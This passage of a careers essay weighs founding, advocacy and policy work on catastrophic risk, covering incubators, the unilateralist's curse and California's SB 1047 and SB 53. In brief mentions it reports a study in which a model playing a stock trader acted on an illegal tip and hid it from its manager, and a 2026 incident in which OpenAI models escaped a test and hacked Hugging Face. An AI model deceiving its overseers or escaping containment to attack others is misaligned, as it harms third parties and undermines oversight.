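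It is also unclear how much of this applies to catastrophic risk, since most of the charities work on health, poverty or animals. Kagel's example of a useful failure is the Maternal Health Initiative, whose founders collected their own data, found that the evidence behind their idea didn't hold up in practice, and closed. A nonprofit trying to prevent engineered pandemics could be just as wrong and never find out, though Ruth could at least check whether AI companies changed their models after seeing her results.

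She couldn't take her idea to the incubator's next round in any case. That round starts in February 2027, and Ambitious Impact says it is only for work on animals.

### Incubators for AI safety

Similar programmes for AI safety are much newer. Catalyze Impact ran its first in the winter of 2024–25, and *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* describes the organisations that came out of it. One tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. Another runs fellowships for employees of the leading AI companies who want to improve safety there.

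When Catalyze was raising money for a pilot, it had proposed better measures than the number of launches. *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator* set a target that at least 30% of the organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, and suggested that they present at least four papers at leading conferences within two years. In a group of eleven, four organisations would have to raise that much to meet the first target. At least one founder from the programme raised only $125,000 and has since stopped.

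Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) lists several other incubators, including Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and Constellation's incubator. Kidd, of MATS, credits Halcyon with helping to launch Goodfire and Transluce, which both study how AI models work internally. This evidence does not yet give a survival rate, and people who run or admire incubators naturally mention the organisations that did well.

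### Four organisations

Alvea was a biotechnology company founded in late 2021, when the Omicron variant of Covid was spreading. Two of its founders had used machine learning to design proteins, and another was a former lawyer and professional poker player. Investors and donors funded it to develop a DNA vaccine that would keep at room temperature. By its own account, Alvea got a new drug into a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, sooner after its founding than any other start-up had.

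The pandemic then changed, and the vaccine no longer looked likely to help on a large scale. Alvea dropped it while still following up the trial's participants. It spent about a year trying other uses for its speed, including developing drugs for other companies, but found nothing that seemed both valuable enough and fundable. It returned the remaining money to its investors. Around 50 people had worked there, some of whom had left jobs at short notice or moved across an ocean. They also helped start Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit that does early research on medicines and vaccines against biological threats, so some of the work continued.

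Alvea seems to have been competently run. Its founders did the difficult thing they had set out to do, but it turned out not to matter much. Fast vaccine development could be extremely valuable in the next pandemic, but it needs funding until then.

The founder who raised $125,000, a machine learning engineer, had a less orderly path. They finished a MATS fellowship in autumn 2024, quit an engineering job, and wanted to build a system to run AI safety experiments automatically. They spent most of the first half of 2025 on a demonstration and on unsuccessful grant applications. The money came from a funder who had first said no, then changed their mind after an email that took three hours to write. By the end of January 2026, the founder had parted on good terms with two co-founders.

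The first solid result came about 16 months after the start. The founder used a month and about $30,000 of computing to nearly triple the system's average score on a set of AI research tasks. But a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it, and AI companies had meanwhile built several of its features into their own tools. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, turned down a $1 million budget in April 2026 because the founder had too little research experience. The founder now thinks that the experiments should have come six to ten months earlier, that others should have seen the work much sooner, and that the product perhaps shouldn't have been built at all.

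Arkose ran out of money and closed even though it had users. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held individual calls with 311 machine learning professionals to interest them in AI safety. It reported that 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement, but only 52% gave feedback straight after that call, so the true share may be lower. Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work and received little or no feedback with the rejections. Outsiders can't tell whether the funders had a good reason to doubt the calls or made a mistake.

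Apollo Research did better. Marius Hobbhahn, who had studied for a PhD in machine learning and been a MATS fellow, announced it with several colleagues in May 2023. About six months later, they showed that a language model playing a stock trader would act on an illegal tip and then hide this from its manager. Policymakers could understand the result immediately, and Apollo is still testing models for deception. Its founders had relevant technical experience and produced a striking result while the subject was new. The same was true of Alvea's founders, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from four cases.

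### Who pays and what failure costs

The first year is often easier to fund than later ones. The incubator's charities get their first-year funding from a network of about thirty individual donors, and about 85% of the programme's participants succeed in raising it. In the year to March 2025, the nine new charities received roughly $130,000 to $160,000 each on average. In AI safety, Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* offers nonprofit teams around $50,000 to $300,000.

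Then the founders have to persuade somebody else to fund them. The incubator has secured $500,000 a year for charities between one and three years old, because so many struggled to raise money at that stage. If it launches nine charities a year and they all survive, that is less than $30,000 a year each. Ruth has a donor for her first year but not her second, and she ought to ask that donor now what results would justify another grant. She would probably have to start applying for that grant after about six months.

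Small amounts of funding can also do harm by keeping a project barely alive. More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors, and the rest could not have paid two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. The founder worked largely unpaid, at times spending $5,000 a month of personal savings, and burnt out. A well-paid engineer can perhaps recover from that, but someone with student debt or a child might not, and should insist on a salary from the start.

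When an organisation fails, the field loses more in capable people's time than in money. A large funder could pay for many attempts at $125,000 each and still gain overall if one of them worked. The loss of time is especially large when founders hire before they know whether their idea is any good. When Kagel's team estimates a charity's impact, it subtracts what the staff could have done elsewhere. This seems right, though few founders do it for their own organisations.

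### Joining instead

Ruth could get much of a founder's education by joining an organisation with five or ten people. She would see how it raises money and what its users complain about. She would also have a salary, and if it closed after 18 months she would have lost much less than its founders. Alvea's staff learned how a drug gets from an idea to a trial, regardless of what happened to the vaccine. But an early employee doesn't choose the problem or make the hardest decisions.

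A PhD may be poor preparation for founding a charity. The incubator's co-founder said academics had consistently struggled in its programme and entrepreneurs had done well. But the incubator gives most of its founders an idea that its researchers have already studied, whereas Ruth and her friend would have to assess their own idea. The co-founder also thought the programme suited people who had been working on doing good for a long time, and Ruth has not.

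Kidd argues that AI safety needs many more founders, and wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The number of researchers is growing by about 25% a year, which would make the field only about six times as large by then. Kidd believes that new research organisations and training programmes would speed up this growth, but admits to an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and to having less evidence than the argument needs.

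One critic in the comments agreed that more people should found organisations, but thought employing more people was a bad reason to do it, since existing organisations can hire plenty of them. The critic worried mainly about founders' judgement, because a nonprofit can carry on with a useless idea for as long as its funders like it, whereas a company with a useless product loses its customers. The critic therefore thought nonprofit founders need to understand the problem unusually well themselves. In the critic's experience, the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot about the problem. Kidd agreed that founders should work hard on their ideas, but didn't think they all had to publish research.

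The critic's argument seems stronger for someone of 23. Kidd's case is about great founders, and Ruth has no evidence yet that she would be one. A year or two at an organisation that already tests AI models would give her some, along with the industry experience that Azoulay and colleagues found so useful. The case for founding now is stronger if her friend already has that experience, or if nobody else is likely to build the tests in time. Before deciding, she and her friend could run the pilot from the earlier table. Kagel's team now tries to provoke disagreements between possible co-founders early in the programme to see whether they can resolve them, and a month of real work would probably test Ruth and her friend in the same way.

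### When one person acts for everyone

A failed nonprofit usually wastes some money, but one that handles dangerous information could leave the world worse off than if nobody had founded it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why good intentions don't prevent this. When several people could each take some step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so and hadn't. Austin expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

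In the model, each person's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus a random error. Everyone wants what is best for the world and goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project is good. If N people can act and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N.

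| People who could act | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in the model is reckless or biased. The problem comes entirely from letting the highest estimate decide, as in the optimiser's curse.

One remedy is for each person to ask what they would believe if they knew that everyone else had decided against the project. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where projects are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary about as much as the errors in people's estimates. In that case, two people should each act only if their estimate of the project's value is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

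Voting also works in this model. If five people can act and each follows their own judgement, the harmful project goes ahead 58% of the time. If they wait for three of the five to approve, it goes ahead about 3% of the time, and a good project with a value of +1 still goes ahead 97% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be a mistake, because the good project would then go ahead only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic person now decides for everyone. Real groups also share errors, and a vote can't correct a mistake that all five people make because they have read the same forum posts.

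*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already have many reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty and fear of losing their funding. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history on balance, because much progress came from people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. A commenter replied that past inventors could rarely do anything irreversible to the whole world, and that this may no longer be true. Another suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which preserves the independent opinions that make a vote useful.

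The same disagreement runs through the comments on Kidd's post. The critic pointed out that the most prominent founders to come out of concern about AI safety are arguably those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most powerful models. Kidd, who had in mind organisations such as METR and Apollo, counted about 150 that promote safety and knew of only two start-ups from the field that sell training data or environments to AI companies. This count is not very reassuring, because the harm from one company that intensifies a race could outweigh the good done by a hundred small nonprofits. Another commenter thought founders in AI safety should be more cautious than ordinary ones, because investors in an ordinary start-up can lose only what they put in, whereas the world can lose much more.

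Most of what Ruth would do as a founder doesn't raise this problem. If she registers a charity or interviews officials and it turns out to be a waste of time, she can stop. But once she publishes a test that others could misuse, nobody can take it back. Even the reply to Bostrom and colleagues accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution. Ruth should ask people who work on biosecurity whether anyone has had the same idea and dropped it, since she might not otherwise know about groups that quietly decided against publishing. She and her friend should also agree, before they have results they're proud of, on who else must approve a release and how many of them have to say yes.

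## What policy staff and advocates have achieved

A legislature protects fairly well against one optimist acting for everyone, but it also lets any one of many people stop a bill. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a bill sometimes faces a dozen points where it can fail. If it had an independent 90% chance of surviving each one, it would become law about 28% of the time. Ruth gave her campaign to make AI companies test whether their models help people make pathogens a 30% chance, which was at least reasonable.

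### Four kinds of work

Policy researchers work out what a rule should say and what it would cost. Government staff decide what their bosses read, and often draft the text of rules. Lobbyists try to persuade particular officials to support or change a measure. Public campaigners try to make voters care enough that ignoring the issue would hurt officials politically. Many organisations do more than one of these, but American tax law limits lobbying by charities, so some set up a separate arm to lobby.

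| Work | Skills | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Understanding both the technology and the law, and writing recommendations an official could adopt | A graduate degree, a research fellowship or a junior think-tank job |
| Government staff | Writing fast on unfamiliar subjects, discretion, knowledge of procedure | An internship, an election campaign or a placement fellowship |
| Lobbying | Knowing who decides and what they need, bargaining over wording | Legislative staff work, law or corporate government affairs |
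| Public campaigning | Organising volunteers, dealing with journalists, coping with hostility | Volunteering, journalism or a campaign on another issue |

One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would rather a newcomer met 50 people in Washington than wrote 50 pages. The expert accepted that somebody still has to write the 50 pages, because a few staff read them once they are ready to work out the details.

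80,000 Hours also says that moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse, because advocacy groups like to hire people who have worked in government, while government employers look through applicants' social media. It gives no figures for either move, but the reasons make sense and favour taking the committee job before starting a campaign. If Ruth spent the summer attacking committee members online, she could make the job harder to get.

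### Policy fellowships

TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. An outside organisation pays the fellows, so an office gets someone it might not have had the budget to hire. Each programme may therefore add people to government, even though the next applicant would usually take the place of any fellow who declined.

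The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a policy fellowship since 1973. It has told applicants that roughly 40% to 50% of its fellows stay in policy and 20% to 25% return to the sector they came from. Talos, the European programme, reports a retention rate of 70%. The difference is very weak evidence about which programme trains people better, because the American fellowship mostly recruits scientists with doctorates, many of whom can return to research, whereas Talos selects people who already want to work on AI policy. TechCongress and Horizon also choose people keen to work in government, so a high retention rate at either would partly reflect that choice.

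Ruth would learn more by asking how many of the committee's last ten fellows wanted to stay and how many it hired. She should also ask who pays the fellows. In 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows, funded largely by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), were working in offices that shaped AI policy. Critics thought the donors' worries about extinction were drawing attention away from other harms. An aide funded this way should probably tell colleagues before they learn about it from the press.

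### The first California bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, became interested in AI risk through conversations with people there. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which relies mainly on anonymous supporters of the bill, one of these conversations was with a woman who had only just learned that states had senators and who worked out what to say in the car on the way to his office.

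Wiener announced his aims and looked for organisations to help write a full bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action became co-sponsors. Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing cluster and got a provision for one into the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that the sponsors had supplied much of the technical detail but that Wiener had been deeply involved in the text himself.

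Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. By August the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have to test for dangerous abilities, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and undergo an annual audit. The state could hold a developer liable if it broke these rules and its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

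The bill's supporters included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, a large service workers' union and the screen actors' union. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investor Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Gavin Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reports. Each side had a poll in its favour. Supporters and opponents then agreed on the wording of a new poll, in which Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%.

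In July Anthropic had offered support if Wiener made certain changes, such as removing broad powers to punish companies before any harm occurred. On 15 August he made many of them. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists these among others:

- Wiener dropped the proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main duties to an existing agency.
- Fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
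- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
- False statements about compliance would no longer count as perjury.

Anthropic (2024) then wrote that it still had concerns but that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks. Most of the bill's opponents did not soften their position. Calvin thought that the opposition had grown louder as the bill grew weaker, because many opponents feared the bill itself less than the stricter laws it might lead to. If that is right, no concession on the details could have won those opponents over.

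The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Astral Codex Ten did not find this believable, since no opponent had asked the state to regulate small models too, and suspected the influence of wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway. Outsiders can't know why Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models, so the bill's limited coverage was probably not his main objection.

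### The second bill

Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend another approach. In their final report, published in June 2025, they favoured transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced a placeholder bill, SB 53, in January, and he now had recommendations that the governor had asked for. Economic Security California Action and Encode were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, which works on state AI laws.

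This time Anthropic helped with technical questions and publicly supported the bill. Encode was one of the main organisers of a letter of support from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Opponents mostly made their case in Wiener's office instead of in the press. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that they complained about paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and conflicting state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed certain federal or international frameworks as compliant.

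The bill was at its strongest in July, before Wiener accepted two rounds of amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents. They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million a year to $500 million. At least one change made the bill stricter. After the committee's chair questioned the definition of a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, Wiener lowered the number to 50. The Assembly passed the final version by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

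| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Must be public, but the developer sets its own standards |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
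| Liability for a catastrophe | Yes, if the developer broke the rules | No new liability, but fines of up to $1 million for violations |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large AI developer to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

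### The law's first test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, its first AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury or fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

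Wiener says that Newsom should have signed the original bill. It is harder to tell whether the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered the hack. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a late edit limited reports of stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to cases in which someone was hurt. Even without that edit, the clause might not have applied to an attack on another company. New York's legislature had passed a broader bill, which covered events that showed an increased risk of serious harm.

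SB 53, though weak, led to more activity. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the state's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The same month, Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, kill switches and wider incident reporting. These are close to measures he had vetoed in SB 1047 or Wiener had given up to get SB 53 passed. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends this kind of law as a way to collect evidence for better ones.

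None of this shows that a catastrophe has become less likely. A published safety plan reduces risk only if a company behaves more carefully because of it, or if someone uses the information to stop something dangerous.

### How much one advocate changed

Suppose SB 53 needed the support of any two of its three sponsors to pass. It would still have passed if one had dropped out, so each sponsor's counterfactual impact is zero, even though the bill would have failed with none of them. If it had needed all three, each could truthfully claim credit for the whole law, and a donor who added up their reports would count three laws. Dividing the credit equally avoids this double counting, but Ruth can't use it to work out what would change if she joined one of them.

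Ruth could instead think about how much her work changes the bill's chance of passing. If the bill faces twelve obstacles, with a 90% chance of clearing each, and her work raises its chance at one committee hearing to 95%, its overall chance rises from 28.2% to 29.8%. That increase could be worth a year's work if the law mattered enough. But to detect it reliably, a researcher would need to compare about 13,000 bills with her help to 13,000 without it.

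People who evaluate advocacy usually trace how a single decision came about. They look for evidence that would be likely if the advocate had made the difference and unlikely otherwise. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the advocacy group Encode caused a particular clause, and finds a dated email in which Encode proposed its exact wording. If such an email would turn up 60% of the time when Encode was responsible and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the probability rises to 72%. A press release in which Encode takes credit is much weaker evidence. If the group would publish one 90% of the time when it deserved the credit and 70% of the time when it didn't, the probability rises only from 30% to 36%.

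By this standard, there is good evidence that the sponsors helped write both bills. 80,000 Hours says that advocates played a crucial role in passing SB 53, but it based its article partly on the advice of anonymous experts, some of whom were advocates. The evidence on who weakened the bill is poor. Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they couldn't say who had made individual edits. The narrower protection for whistleblowers is one exception. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing secrets, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

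Researchers can run experiments on smaller questions, such as whether contacting legislators changes what they do. Wiblin recommends that people write to, call and visit their representatives, who take contact seriously when it requires effort. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised legislators' support for the bill by about 12 percentage points. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with professional lobbyists in two states and found no detectable effect on what legislators did. Constituents may have more influence than lobbyists, or the Michigan bill may have been unusually easy to support. Neither study involved an industry that was spending heavily on the other side.

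Few people do this work, so an additional person is more likely to make a difference. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California.

### Stopping a federal moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. SB 53 would have been pointless if the ban had survived. Senator Ted Cruz promoted the ban in the Senate, where he tied it to federal money for broadband.

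80,000 Hours credits the moratorium's defeat to an unusual mixture of child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was worried about children and musicians, agreed to a five-year version with exemptions, then withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* nevertheless describes Cruz's failure as narrow. That is fair, because many Republicans might have accepted the compromise if Blackburn had kept to it, and most senators joined the winning side only once it was clearly winning. The final count is therefore almost no evidence of whose efforts decided the outcome. Blackburn's stated concerns suggest that groups representing children and artists mattered more than those worried about extinction, though the groups worried about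 extinction may have helped hold the coalition together.

Advocates who block a bill usually have to be ready to block it again. Cruz returned to the idea soon after this victory, and the Justice Department now has a task force that targets state AI laws.

### A letter from employees

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These employees are hard to replace, which gives them influence over their employers that ordinary petitioners lack. They are also harder to dismiss as ignorant of the technology.

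In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. The letter may have made this easier by showing them that many of their own staff would approve. But OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, and AI was improving quickly, so the executives had other reasons to speak. Private messages in which they discussed the letter would be much better evidence of its influence than the order of events. As Moses notes, people still disagree about what "pacing the frontier" would involve.

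Such a win can be temporary. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on AI for military targeting, and Google stopped that work. It has since agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes".

### Securing Soviet warheads

Arms control offers a case with a clearer result. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the country, partly to secure the weapons. They withdrew the plan in November because colleagues were afraid to vote for foreign aid during a recession.

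A Harvard group that included Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked in the Pentagon, had just finished a study of the danger, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Campbell, Carter, Miller and Zraket, 1991). Nunn recruited a Republican partner, Richard Lugar, and Carter briefed a group of senators over breakfast. Staff and outside experts helped turn the idea into a narrower measure, and within days the Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8. Congress made $400 million available. Over the next two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all of theirs by 1996.

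The failed plan is a useful comparison because it came only a few weeks before the successful one. In that time the measure became cheaper and more focused on weapons, it gained a senior Republican, and senators heard from someone who had studied the problem in detail. The Soviet Union was also collapsing faster, which might have changed votes by itself. The three countries also had other reasons to give up their warheads, including pressure from Washington and Moscow. Still, having fewer warheads in unstable places is much closer to a reduction in catastrophic risk than a published safety plan is.

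Carter's part in this would have been hard to plan as a career. His group's study would probably have had far less effect if they had finished it two years later. Nunn also had more to show his colleagues because the group had started work before anyone needed the study.

### Working inside and outside

Advocates disagree about how far to adapt to what politicians will currently accept. Insiders build trust with officials and look for changes those officials can agree to. Outsiders use protests, blunt public messages and pressure from voters to change what officials can get away with. Wiener's sponsors won SB 53 mostly through an insider strategy. Wiblin argues for a broad public movement partly because insiders are too few to show what ordinary people think.

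Insiders worry that clumsy advocates will damage everyone's reputation. Legislators' staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting might make it harder for other groups to get meetings. It adds that illegal or violent tactics are immoral and ineffective. But it accepts that advocates can also be too cautious, and so understate how serious a problem is or miss their chance to act. For example, an aide who has heard only about "responsible innovation" has no reason to treat the matter as urgent.

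Experiments give some support to each side. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme actions such as blocking roads and damaging property reduced people's support for the movement responsible. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Both papers measured the reactions of ordinary people who read about protests, and a committee chair may not distinguish so carefully between two organisations that both say AI could kill everyone.

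Advocates also disagree about which allies to seek. After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters suggested joining unions, actors and critics of disinformation in a much broader campaign against AI companies. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten, warned that this would turn AI safety into a generic left-wing cause, and suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts that more people could support. SB 53 fits his advice fairly well. There is also some support for a broad campaign in the defeat of the moratorium, although that coalition included conservatives and was blocking a law rather than writing one. Blocking a law probably makes a broad coalition easier to hold together, because its members have to agree only on what they oppose.

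### The case for funding advocacy

Michael Dickens thinks donors should give much more money to advocacy. In a review for Rethink Priorities, Dickens cites an estimate that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. By the estimate in the review's summary, work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. In a survey, AI safety leaders also ranked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field. Dickens adds that research brings the most benefit over decades, which the world may not have, and that companies and governments must act on a finding before it makes anyone safer.

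The ratio of researchers to advocates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows what it should be. The research needed might range from one good model law shared by twenty advocates to twenty papers for a single clause. The argument about timing is stronger. If important decisions will come within five years, a donor should want people who can already explain a proposal to the officials who will make those decisions.

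Dickens accepts that advocacy can backfire but thinks people have to take this risk at some point, since laws don't pass without advocacy. Dickens's review of research on protests found that peaceful ones increased public support, and Dickens infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm. This is encouraging, but a lobbyist can lose an official's trust without changing public opinion. Dickens, who reports having no background in policy, also suspects that talking to policymakers takes less skill than many people assume. 80,000 Hours, which consulted people with policy backgrounds, recommends that anyone without relevant experience spend a year or so in a related job.

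A more basic criticism is that advocates may be asking for the wrong policy. Dickens considers a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI the best way to prevent extinction. In an earlier essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that a pause would also slow down safety researchers, because they learn by working with increasingly capable models. She adds that it could move development to less careful countries, and that progress could be sudden once the pause ended because better chips would have accumulated. The risk of development moving abroad is part of why Dickens prefers international agreements to national rules. If Belrose is right, advocates for a pause would do more harm the more skilled they were. But her argument doesn't count against laws that require tests or reports, which are closer to what Ruth has in mind.

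Dickens also called SB 1047 a near-win. A law did follow, but only after its supporters had given up liability and audits. Dickens reads history as showing that weak rules lead to stronger ones more often than not, and California's moves since the Hugging Face hack are consistent with that. But those moves might equally be a response to the hack, which would have alarmed officials even without a weak law in place.

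The testing Ruth wants to make compulsory is roughly what SB 1047 required and SB 53 left out. Before she plans a campaign, she could ask the sponsors which person insisted on removing it and what that person would accept now. A name and an objection would give her a starting point. If the sponsors can only say that the politics weren't right, she would probably learn more from a year on the committee.

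## What employers say they lack and what applicants meet

Ruth is lucky to have three offers. Many capable people who want to work on catastrophic risk apply for a year and get none, while the organisations that turn them down complain of a talent gap, a shortage of people able to do a job that employers or funders would pay for. Newcomers have often taken this complaint to mean that the jobs are easy to get.

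### What employers report

The evidence from employers is a few small surveys and sets of interviews. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, leaders of effective altruist organisations rated the value of recruiting people with various skills over the next five years. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) summarises interviews about hiring, and MATS did a new set of interviews at the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers the people AI safety organisations struggle to find. *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026) reports where people at a small summit on existential risk wanted more resources to go.

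| Source | When | Who answered | What they most wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2024 | 25 people at a leaders' forum, plus 7 from other organisations | Leadership and strategy, management, government and policy expertise, media skills |
| Kidd | Early 2024 | 31 researchers, leaders, funders and others | Researchers who can run experiments quickly |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | 38 leaders | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know about AI |
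| MATS | Late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Senior researchers who can supervise others |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders* | February 2026 | 59 people who agreed to publication | More resources for advocacy and policy |

None of these sources gives a response rate, though Rethink Priorities describes the rate for its seven extra organisations as low. 80,000 Hours reported themes without giving the exact questions or any counts, and MATS calls its 2025 report a set of impressions, not a quantitative study.

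Most of the more recent answers suggest that people who can run things are scarcer than bright beginners. In the 2024 survey, leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training came last with 3.0. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that more than ten hiring managers struggled to find people who could lead work independently. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* counts the skills listed in three years of adverts on 80,000 Hours' job board. For leadership posts, employers most often wanted management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and cared little about research skills.

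Leaders mostly know about their own vacancies. If all 38 people in the 80,000 Hours survey needed a chief of staff to take work off a chief executive's hands, the shortage would look overwhelming, but 38 hires would end it. The results also depend on who is invited. The organisers of the 2024 forum had invited people with a particular focus on branding and funding, which may partly explain why media skills were rated so highly.

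### The vote for advocacy

80,000 Hours cites a ranking of advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. That ranking comes from the February 2026 summit, where organisers asked a slightly different question. They asked which of 14 sub-fields were "most important to direct significantly more resources to", and 58 people chose up to three each. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States got the most votes. Technical research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. If everyone had used all three votes, the average sub-field would have got 21%, so technical research was only somewhat below average.

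A vote for more resources also does not show that jobs are unfilled. 80,000 Hours warns that advocacy is a small job market and that people without relevant experience may struggle to find full-time work in it.

One critic said the summit's invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that the organisers had given them widely read memos arguing for some of the priorities they then voted for. An organiser replied that many invitees had probably voted before reading them. Another critic thought the summit had probably left out some of the strongest dissenters, including people who campaign for a pause. Those campaigners would presumably have voted for advocacy too, so I doubt the guest list explains advocacy's high rank.

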